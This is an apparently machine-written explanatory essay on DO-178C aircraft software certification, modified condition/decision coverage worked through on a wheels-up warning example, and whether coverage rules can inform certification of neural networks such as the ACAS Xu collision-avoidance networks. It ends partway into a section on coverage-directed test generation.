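# Whether the structural coverage rules for aircraft software can apply to neural networks

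## How aircraft software is approved, and how a neural network differs from it

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised, and developers of safety-critical aircraft software have to report it. They test the program against its requirements, look for code the tests never reached, and account for any they find. Where a failure could destroy the aircraft, they must meet a strict form of the measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each true-or-false condition in the code can, on its own, change the outcome of the decision that contains it. Engineers now want to put neural networks on aircraft, and a neural network has very few such conditions written into it. Whether the coverage rules can still serve their purpose for neural networks depends on what that purpose is, and so on how aircraft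 software is approved.

### DO-178C and its levels

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the standard used for nearly all civil aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed it in 2011, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. The standard is not law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it through a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness regulations. An applicant who chooses this means must follow it in full. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) and requires anyone using an alternative to show an equivalent level of software safety for each product. Applicants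 could therefore, at least formally, offer other kinds of evidence if the standard turns out not to fit neural networks.

Most of DO-178C consists of objectives, each with a description of the evidence that satisfies it. Two typical objectives, from the project records in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), are that the high-level requirements are verifiable and that they are traceable to the system requirements.

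The number of objectives that apply depends on how bad a failure would be. Engineers work out how each aircraft function could fail and grade the consequences using definitions in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, describes how levels are assigned. Each function gets a level from A to E, the designers choose an architecture (with backups or monitors, say), and each piece of software in that architecture then gets its own level.

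| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour, on the order of | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 |
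| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 or less | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

The rates in the third column cover failures from all causes. Nobody calculates such a rate for the software alone. According to AVSI, safety assessments treat software only qualitatively. Assessors assume that if the developers met the objectives for the level, a design error will not contribute to the hazard. There is good reason for this, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. AVSI cites a 1993 argument by Butler and Finelli that testing alone cannot in practice establish the confidence that safety-critical software needs. The case for Level A software therefore depends heavily on how people built it and what they can see inside it.

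### From requirements to code

For example, a system requirement might be that an aircraft must warn its crew when it is about to land with its wheels up. The software team would turn this into a high-level requirement to sound the warning whenever the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. A low-level requirement would name the signals, their units and how often the software reads them. A programmer would then write a line of code with two true-or-false conditions. At each step, the team would record a link between the new item and the one it came from, and it would link the tests in the same way. Engineers call this two-way traceability. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) stress that these links must exist whatever style of development the team uses.

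A reviewer can follow the links down from each requirement to check that it was implemented in code and that some test exercises it. The reviewer can also follow the links up from any line of code to find the requirement behind it. If there is none, the line may be doing something that no requirement specifies, which certifiers call unintended function.

This process works best when the requirements are precise enough to determine what the system must do for a given input. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, calls such requirements actionable specifications. They have the form "if condition ψ holds before program S runs, then S finishes in a state where φ holds". In the landing-gear example, ψ is "below 500 feet with the gear not locked" and φ is "the warning is sounding". A tester with such a specification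 knows the right answer before running the test.

According to AVSI, testing software against its requirements and being able to inspect the structure of its design together support two claims, that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else. Structural coverage mostly supports the second claim.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It consists of units in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the outputs, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. In the simplest design, each hidden unit takes the values of all the units in the layer before it, multiplies each value by a number called a weight, and adds up the products along with one more number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which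 outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the whole step for one layer as

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), with ReLU(x) = max(0, x),

where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the grid of weights leading into it, and Bᵢ its biases.

They also give a toy network in which one input feeds two hidden units through weights of 1 and −1. These feed one output, again through weights of 1 and −1, and the biases are zero. If the input is 3, the first hidden unit outputs 3 and the second, which computes −3, outputs 0, so the result is 3. If the input is −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, which the last weight turns into −3. The output always equals the input. This isn't obvious from the list of four weights, though with so few it takes only a minute to work out.

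In a real network, a training program sets the weights rather than a person. The weights start out random, and the program adjusts them using examples. In supervised learning, the usual form, each example pairs an input with the correct output. The program runs the input through the network, uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the output is from the correct one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce this error. It repeats this over the whole set of training examples, often many times. The developers hold back other examples to check that the network also does well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

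Some networks keep adjusting their weights in service. AVSI expects the first uses in commercial aviation to exclude such networks, partly because a system that changes itself after approval is no longer under configuration control. Dmitriev and colleagues also exclude them from their analysis. The network that flies is therefore frozen. It consists of a fixed file of weights and the inference code, the ordinary program that reads the weights and does the multiplying and adding. The same code will behave quite differently if it loads a different file of the same shape.

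A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is a neural network that people use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. It can have billions of weights, and no list of requirements specifies the right output for each input.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have used the small neural networks built for ACAS Xu as a test case since 2017, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists several verification studies of them. ACAS Xu is the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

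The original system does this with a lookup table. Seven values describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers divided these into a grid of 120 million points and used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to compute a score for each advisory at each point. In flight, the software looks up the scores and chooses the advisory with the best one.

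Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table of advisory scores fills more than 2 gigabytes even after thinning by a factor of 180, which is too large for older certified avionics, which would need something under 120 megabytes. So they trained a network on the table's entries. Squared error was a poor loss function for this because the two best advisories have almost equal scores in many encounters, so a tiny error can swap them. The network trained this way reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. A loss function with extra penalties for errors that favour the wrong advisory raised that to between 90 and 94 per cent.

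The resulting network took up 2.4 megabytes but needed fifty times as long as the table to produce an answer. Because it was so slow, 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run for any given state.

In the version Katz and colleagues studied, each of the 45 networks has five inputs (the five remaining variables), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the lowest score marks the best. Each network therefore has 300 ReLU units and 13,305 weights and biases, with just under 600,000 of them across all 45 networks. The version Julian and colleagues describe has 45 units per layer and treats the highest score as best, but its design is otherwise the same.

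In a simulation of 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues' final set of networks had a near mid-air collision in 1.45 of every 10,000, against 1.47 for the table, though the networks reversed the direction of their advice a little more often. They remain a research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the decision logic as a set of large tables and proposes a different way to shrink them.

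This network is a more favourable case for a certifier than most neural networks. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance without machine learning, so, Goodloe argues, they can write an actionable specification for it. The table also provides a reference answer at 120 million points. For a network that recognises a hummingbird in a photograph, Goodloe's contrasting example, the certifier has only more photographs to use as a reference.

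### Where the behaviour sits

Even in this favourable case the trail from requirement to code breaks off, and two episodes in Julian and colleagues show where.

The table includes a rule against ending an alert too soon. If the previous advisory was a turn, and flying straight from the current position would bring the two aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table penalizes "clear of conflict". The small networks reproduced this rule badly because the penalty starts abruptly and a network of this kind is a continuous function. The researchers therefore removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output with a few lines of geometry. A reviewer could not locate the rule in the network's weights, but can find it in those lines, link it to a requirement, and test it on either side of 4,000 feet.

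In the other episode, the researchers tried to speed up the large network by deleting its weakest connections, 2 per cent at a time, and retraining it between deletions. By the time they had deleted 60 per cent, the rate of wrong advisories had doubled. The changes were spread across different types of encounter. The researchers had expected this spread, because a weight in an early layer can affect every value in later layers.

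The network also departs from the table in ways that nobody wrote and that no reviewer could find by reading the program. Before any pruning, the large network chose a different advisory from the table at about 2 per cent of the grid points, or some 2.4 million encounters. Many of these differences may be harmless and, given the simulation results, some may be improvements.

Goodloe describes the underlying difference between neural networks and conventional software as "the data is the algorithm". Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace trained weights to particular functions, which means the network itself cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. They find a way around this at Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, but those objectives do apply from Level C upwards.

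Regulators have started to issue separate guidance for machine learning, but the coverage rules in DO-178C predate it. They are based on the assumption that a program's behaviour is written in its code, so any code the tests have not reached represents unchecked behaviour. In the ACAS Xu networks, the code is a short arithmetic routine, and the behaviour is determined by 600,000 numbers that the routine reads from a file. It is therefore unclear whether measuring coverage, either of lines of code or of units in the network, can still give a certifier useful information about such a system.

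## Modified condition/decision coverage, defined and worked through

DO-178C defines its coverage measures in terms of statements, decisions and conditions. A statement is a single instruction, such as one that gives a variable a new value. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as "the height is below 500 feet", with no *and* or *or* inside it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reproduces the formal definition from the glossary of DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard: "a Boolean expression containing no Boolean operators". DO-178C also allows a condition to contain a *not*, as *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains. A decision is the whole expression made up of conditions and operators, and a condition standing alone is a decision too.

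Suppose the designers of the wheels-up warning add another trigger, so that it also sounds when the flaps are in the landing position. The line of code becomes "if (A or B) and C then sound the warning", where

- A is "the height is below 500 feet",
- B is "the flaps are in the landing position",
- C is "the landing gear is not locked down".

Three letters describe a test. TFT means that A is true, B is false and C is true, so the aircraft is low with its flaps up and its gear up, and the warning should sound.

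### The coverage measures

Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once. The test TFT achieves this alone, since it makes the program reach the statement that sounds the warning. A program that always sounded the warning would also pass this test.

Decision coverage requires tests that make every decision come out both true and false, and that use every entry and exit point in the program. TFT and FFT achieve it, because the warning sounds in one and not in the other. But B is false and C is true in both tests, so they would give the same results if the program just read "if A".

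Condition coverage requires every condition to take both values, whether or not the decision does. TTF and FFT achieve it, since A, B and C are each true once and false once. But the warning should stay silent in both tests, so a program with no working warning would pass. Condition/decision coverage rules this out by requiring the decision to take both values too. TTT and FFF satisfy it, but all three conditions change at once, so these tests can't distinguish the correct decision from "A and B and C", or from A alone.

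Multiple condition coverage means that the tests try every combination of condition values in each decision. This decision has eight combinations, and a program that gives the right answer on all eight has the right logic for it.

MC/DC falls between these last two. It requires everything that condition/decision coverage does, and the tests must also show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. Under DO-178B, testers show this by "varying just that condition while holding fixed all other possible conditions".

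DO-178C keeps the scheme that Hayhurst and colleagues set out from DO-178B, in which each step up from Level D adds one structural measure.

| Level | Requirements that tests must cover | Statement coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | High-level and low-level | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | High-level and low-level | Yes | No | No |
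| D | High-level only | No | No | No |

### Four tests for the warning

Four of the eight combinations achieve MC/DC for (A or B) and C. The last column below shows how a faulty program behaves when its author has forgotten the flaps condition, B, and written "if A and C".

| Test | Situation | Correct result | Result if the program omits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | Low, flaps up, gear up | Sounds | Sounds |
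| FFT | High, flaps up, gear up | Silent | Silent |
| FTT | High, flaps in landing position, gear up | Sounds | Silent |
| TFF | Low, flaps up, gear locked down | Silent | Silent |

An independence pair is two tests that demonstrate one condition's effect. The pair for A is TFT and FFT, which differ only in A and have different results. The pair for B is FTT and FFT, and the pair for C is TFT and TFF. TFT and FFT each belong to two pairs, so the three pairs take four tests instead of six.

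The faulty program passes both tests that gave decision coverage. It fails on FTT, the only one of the four tests in which the flaps should trigger the warning.

The tester needs the requirement, though, to think of trying the flaps with FTT. A coverage tool running on the faulty program would measure only the decision "A and C", and TFT, FFT and TFF are enough to give that decision full MC/DC. The program also passes all three tests. A tool can therefore report complete coverage of a program with a condition missing.

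There is a formula for finding the pairs. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, uses the Boolean difference, which for a decision F and a condition B is

δF/δB = F(with B true) ⊕ F(with B false),

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two sides is true. The difference is true when flipping B would flip the result. For the warning it works out as "C and not A". The flaps therefore matter only when the gear is up and the aircraft is above 500 feet, and both tests in B's pair have to come from that situation. For C the difference is "A or B", which leaves more choice.

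### What can still get through

Four tests settle only four of the eight rows in the decision's truth table. By Chilenski's way of counting, three conditions allow 2⁸ = 256 different functions, and 16 of them agree with the correct one on all four tests. One of the 16 is the correct function and the other 15 are wrong. (With just the two tests for decision coverage, 63 wrong functions would survive.)

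One of the 15 comes from writing *xor*, meaning "one or the other but not both", in place of *or*. Hayhurst and colleagues note that the minimum tests for *or* can't detect this mistake. Here the warning would not sound on TTT, when the aircraft is low with its flaps in the landing position and its gear up, which is the situation the warning is meant for.

Misplaced brackets are another risk, and whether the tests catch them depends on which tests the tester happened to choose. C's effect can be shown with FTF and FTT instead of TFF and TFT. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* shows that the resulting set, FTT, FFT, FTF and TFT, achieves MC/DC for both (A or B) and C and A or (B and C), with identical results for the two. A program with the brackets in the wrong place would pass this set, though not the one with TFF, and would sound the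 warning on every approach below 500 feet, even with the gear down.

MC/DC also treats "the height is below 500 feet" as a single true-or-false item, whatever the number in it. A test at 25 feet makes it true and a test at 30,000 feet makes it false, but a program that used 5,000 feet by mistake would pass both. For comparisons like this, Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing slightly below the threshold, exactly on it and slightly above it. They present this as good requirements-based testing, which goes beyond what MC/DC requires. In the software of five Level A airborne units that Chilenski analysed, about 32 per cent of the conditions were comparisons of some kind. Chilenski proposed extending MC/DC to cover them, but did not settle whether the extra tests would be worth their cost.

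### What counts as a decision

A programmer can write the same warning in two lines:

W := A or B
if W and C then sound the warning

*What is a "Decision" in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* (2002) counts any Boolean expression as a decision, including one in an assignment. The paper is by the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities. CAST rejected the narrower reading of some developers and toolmakers, who counted only points where the program branches, such as an *if*. On that reading, the first line would not be a decision, and nobody would have to show that A and B have any effect. Programmers could then move all their logic into assignments and avoid most of the testing.

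CAST is a little optimistic in adding that MC/DC under this definition will deal with the logic however a programmer distributes it. Hayhurst and colleagues work through code of the same form and find that splitting it reduces the tests needed from four to three. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT give full MC/DC for each of the two lines above. In the first line, they cover only A true, only B true and neither true. In the second, they cover W and C both true, only W true and only C true.

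But B is true only in FTF, where the gear is down and the warning stays silent whatever the first line computes. If that line read "W := A", the warning would still behave correctly in all three tests, so a tester who watched only the warning would miss the omission that the four tests caught. The measure therefore depends on the program's structure as well as its behavior.

### How the number of tests grows

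For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC in its original form needs at least n + 1 tests, and multiple condition coverage needs 2ⁿ if the conditions can vary independently. In a chain of *and*s, for example, one test sets every condition true, and each condition needs one more test in which it alone is false. A chain of *or*s works the same way with true and false swapped.

With three conditions, the number of tests falls only from eight to four. With 36, it falls from about 69 billion to 37. Running all 69 billion at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. One decision in Chilenski's five units, which came from two airplane models in 1995, had 76 conditions.

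However, they are very rare. Of the 20,256 Boolean expressions in those units, only 3,765 had two or more conditions. The other 16,491 had one, and for these MC/DC needs no more tests than decision coverage does. The amount of trouble developers reported is therefore slightly surprising. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents said that meeting the MC/DC requirement was difficult, and 74 per cent called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. They suggest that some of the difficulty came from how little anyone had written on the subject.

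### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The method so far, which holds every other condition fixed, is called unique-cause MC/DC. Its advantage is that nobody has to analyse the logic, because if only one condition changed and the result changed, that condition must be responsible.

It fails when conditions can't vary separately. In (A and B) or (A and C), A occurs twice, and DO-178B counts each occurrence as a distinct condition. A tester would have to change the first A while holding the second fixed, which is impossible. Engineers call such conditions coupled, and they need not share a letter. In Chilenski's example (X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B), any change that flips "X = 0" also flips "X ≠ 0". Sometimes the coupling isn't visible in the expression. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, documents a case of (A or B) and (C or D) where A and C come from the same input signal.

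Masking MC/DC solved this problem by letting other conditions change between the two tests of a pair, as long as they can't influence the outcome. A false input to an *and* masks the other input, because the result is false regardless. Likewise, a true input to an *or* masks the other input, because the result is true regardless. To show the effect of the first A in (A and B) or (A and C), the tester sets B true and C false and then changes A. Both occurrences of A change, but "A and C" stays false, so the change in the result must come from the first A.

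Masking MC/DC also allows more choice of tests when no conditions are coupled. For the wheels-up warning, TTF and TFT form a masking pair for C. B also changes, but this doesn't affect the outcome because A is true in both tests. TTF could therefore replace TFF in the set of four, which unique-cause MC/DC would not allow.

Hayhurst and colleagues say in their tutorial that coupled conditions, the problem that masking solves, occur frequently in avionics. Chilenski, one of those colleagues, found strongly coupled conditions, where one always changes with the other, in only 72 of the 20,256 expressions. The group may have meant looser coupling. Even 72 matter to an applicant at Level A, where the objective applies to every decision. Some developers forbid coupled conditions in their coding standards, and others compromise by allowing masking only for coupled conditions.

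Chilenski compared unique-cause, masking and the compromise, and recommended masking throughout, mainly because more sets of tests satisfy it. In theory, masking can also take fewer tests. Every independence pair consists of one test with a true result and one with a false result. Under masking, one test can belong to many pairs, so t true tests and f false tests can cover up to t × f conditions. The minimum number of tests for n conditions is therefore 2√n, rounded up.

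The decision (A or B) and (C or D) reaches this minimum with four tests. TFTF and FTFT make the decision true, FFTF and TFFF make it false, and each of the four ways of pairing a true test with a false one shows the independent effect of a different condition. Unique-cause MC/DC needs five tests for the same decision. For 76 conditions, the minimum is 18 tests for masking MC/DC and 77 for unique-cause. The difference is probably much smaller in practice, since Chilenski concludes that the two forms require equivalent numbers of tests.

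DO-178B describes only the unique-cause form because research on masking was still under way when it was written. In February 2001, the CAST members at a presentation on masking agreed that it should be acceptable for Level A. General-purpose tools have since adopted the masking form. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how version 14 of GCC, a widely used free compiler, measures it.

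### Where the criterion came from

DO-178A, the edition before DO-178B, called for structural testing without specifying what kind. Hayhurst and colleagues report a legend that some people then wanted multiple condition coverage for all Level A software. DO-178B, which RTCA published in December 1992, adopted MC/DC as a practical alternative. Chilenski of Boeing and Miller of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins gave one of the first published accounts of MC/DC in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994).

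Other industries have since adopted MC/DC, usually for their most critical software. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, highly recommends it at its strictest level, ASIL D. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, does the same at its strictest level, SIL 4. The European Space Agency requires MC/DC for its most critical category of software. NASA's *SWE-219* is the broadest of these rules. It requires project managers to ensure 100 per cent MC/DC for every safety-critical software component, whatever the project's size, and to get a waiver for any shortfall.

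## What a coverage gap tells a certifier

As in the wheels-up warning example, a program can have full MC/DC and still be missing a condition it should have. Regulators require MC/DC anyway because the more obvious evidence, a long run without a failure, would take far too long to collect for the very low failure rates they set.

### What failure-free testing can show

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start by treating a program as a black box. Testers feed it inputs and check its outputs but never look inside. If failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

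e^(−λt).

To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than λ, testers have to run the program without failure for about 3/λ hours. A program that failed at rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failure. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running ten copies side by side would cut this to 34,000 years, and according to Butler and Finelli, the cost of testing such systems rarely allows more than ten.

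*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, so to have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure.

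The target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

The two papers also close off the usual ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as its testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, 23 bugs would have to go before the program was good enough for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years by itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

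Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to make every team's version fail.

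A good track record doesn't help much either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a development method succeed in all n attempts should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next program still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

So regulators also want evidence from inside the program. It gives them a way to find behaviour that the tests have never triggered, without waiting for it to appear in flight. It doesn't supply the missing failure rate, because nobody knows how to convert full MC/DC into one.

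### Tests first, coverage second

Under DO-178C, testers write their tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and work out the expected results in advance. After checking that every requirement has tests, they measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is "a measure, not a method or a test", and dislike the phrase "MC/DC testing" for that reason.

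The second step is necessary because code contains detail that the requirements don't determine. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer might write "Red_On := Red_Light" and another "Red_On := not Green_Light and not Yellow_Light". A tester working from the requirement doesn't know which version the code uses. Two tests, one with the red lamp lit and one with the green, fully cover the first version. They never make Yellow_Light true in the second, so a coverage tool will report a gap.

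RTCA publishes a companion document to the standard, DO-248C, which answers common questions about it without adding requirements. One question is what structural coverage analysis is for. The answer, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce from an earlier edition, lists three purposes:

- to provide evidence that the team verified the code structure as far as its level requires;
- to help demonstrate that the software has no unintended functions;
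- to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were.

The document argues that if tests show every intended function working, and coverage analysis shows that those tests adequately exercised all the code, the code is less likely to contain an unintended function. It claims only "a greater level of confidence" in this. It counts code as "exercised" only if the code has run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. A coverage tool can check only that the code ran.

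### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose the wheels-up warning program also contains this line:

if Maintenance_Mode then silence the warning

The program passes every requirements-based test, but the coverage tool reports that none of them ever made Maintenance_Mode true. DO-178C allows for four explanations, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen list from the previous edition. (That edition spoke of "dead code" where DO-178C has the broader term "extraneous code".)

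| Explanation | What happened | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement calls for silence during maintenance, and the testers overlooked it | Adds a test for that requirement |
| Missing requirement | Mechanics need the function, but nobody wrote it down | Writes the requirement, considers its effect on safety, and tests it |
| Extraneous code | A programmer added the line for laboratory trials and forgot about it | Removes the line and checks what the removal affects |
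| Deactivated code | The line serves another aircraft model that uses the same software | Shows that the line can't run on this model, or tests it in the configuration that uses it |

The tool's report is identical in all four cases, so an engineer has to read the line and find out why it is there. In the third case, if a fault elsewhere set Maintenance_Mode in flight, the crew would get no warning, and no test written from the requirements would have revealed the danger.

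### The five conditions

This kind of diagnosis relies on facts about ordinary programs that the official rationale mostly assumes. A coverage gap is informative if five conditions hold.

1. Separable elements: the structure divides into parts that a set of tests can miss. The maintenance line is such a part, because the program can run for years without carrying out the instruction after "then". But suppose a programmer stores the eight correct answers for the wheels-up warning in a table and writes "Sound := Answers(A, B, C)". Any single test runs this line, whatever the other seven entries contain, and there is no *and* or *or* in it for MC/DC to examine. Seven of the eight answers could be wrong without leaving a gap in statement coverage.

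2. Traceable meaning: someone wrote each element for a reason that a reviewer can recover. If the gap is in "Red_On := not Green_Light and not Yellow_Light", the reviewer can read the name of the untested condition, follow its link to the requirement, and see that the programmer detects red by elimination. The reviewer may then notice that the program will also report red when the light has lost power and all its lamps are dark. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, holds that nothing in the source code of a learned component traces to design intent. In the abstract of another talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer adds that unintended behaviour in conventional software goes with some identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code, whereas in machine learning it may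 emerge from the training data.

3. Uniform behaviour within an element: a few tests can stand for all the inputs that reach it. With "x := 2 * y", a correct result for y = 3 is good evidence about y = 4, because the program does the same arithmetic. With "speed := distance / time", one test covers the line, but the program will still fail when the time is zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't assume continuity in software, which fails on specific and often unobvious combinations of events. Dividing a program at its branches separates many of the places where its behaviour jumps, though not all of them, so testers also try boundary values and out-of-range inputs.

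4. Independent expected results: the right answer comes from somewhere other than the code. Suppose x should be twice y, but the programmer writes "x := y + 2". A tester who works from the code will expect 7 when y is 5, and will get 7. A tester who works from the requirement will expect 10 and find the mistake (unless the test happens to use y = 2). This is one of the reasons RTCA's companion document gives for not accepting tests written from the code. People naturally start to treat what the code does as what it should do.

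5. An available remedy: the team can act on what it finds without disturbing everything else. It can delete "if Maintenance_Mode then silence the warning", work out which other parts of the program use that variable, and retest those. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a safety-critical program. If removing one line changed the program's behaviour everywhere, the team would have to repeat all its tests after each repair, and might well introduce a new fault each time.

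Separable elements and traceable meaning let an engineer find a gap and explain it. How much the team learns from writing a test to close the gap depends on uniform behaviour and independent expected results. If either of these last two is missing, the team can reach 100 per cent coverage and learn very little about whether the program is right.

### Errors found on the HETE-2 satellite

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) is the closest thing to a public trial of the whole procedure. Dupuy and Leveson tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, and its failure could have caused the mission to fail. They first tested it against its specification in a simulator, then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

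Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors, which the first round of tests had seldom triggered. The first three explanations in the table each accounted for some of the gaps. The testers had forgotten a case in which the satellite enters one mode with its solar paddles already deployed. The specification left out several features, including a check that replaces implausible bus voltages (below 1 volt or above 100) with a nominal 28 volts. The team also removed a function for limiting magnetic torque, which the program never called because another part of the software already did the job.

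Most of the new tests showed that the software was correct, but some exposed errors. When a test simulated a bad magnetometer selection, the program used an uninitialized pointer and crashed. When one sun sensor failed, the program discarded the data from all of them, which made sense for a brief interruption but not for a permanent fault.

The most interesting error involved the solar paddles. An early version of the program recorded their state as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but several lines still checked for 1. With its paddles deployed, the satellite would therefore have used the wrong inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists turning. The two matrices were similar enough that the simulated flights looked normal. The error came to light because the tests couldn't make the check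 for 1 come out true.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a weaker criterion would not have been good enough, but they have little evidence for this. Only 11 per cent of the decisions had more than one condition. The one problem they describe as needing MC/DC to find turned out to be harmless, and decision coverage would also have exposed the paddles error. They also had no comparison group, so the study doesn't show whether the same effort spent on other tests would have found as much. It does show that engineers who investigated coverage gaps found real errors that careful testing against the specification had missed.

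### Whether higher coverage means better tests

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests. They then made small changes to the programs, such as negating a condition, and counted how many of these artificial faults each set detected.

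Test sets with higher coverage found more faults. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. But larger sets have higher coverage because they contain more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For one program, a date-handling library, it fell from above 0.8 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

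The study is good evidence against using a coverage percentage to grade a set of tests, but much weaker evidence about Level A software. Its strictest measure, modified condition coverage, requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions, so it is closer to multiple condition coverage than to MC/DC. Even the developers' complete test sets reached only 9 to 70 per cent on that measure, whereas Level A requires full MC/DC. Some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only when it is close to 100 per cent.

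The study also left out any artificial fault that the developers' complete set of tests missed, because the researchers assumed that such a fault made no difference to the program's behaviour. This is a common shortcut, but it excludes every fault in code that those tests never ran. A coverage gap would help to find those faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes themselves recommend coverage for identifying under-tested parts of a program.

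### What happens when coverage becomes the target

Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, studied software much closer to the kind the rule covers. Four of their seven systems came from Rockwell Collins: two parts of a cockpit display manager, and the vertical and lateral mode logic of a flight guidance system. The others were a NASA model of a spacecraft docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

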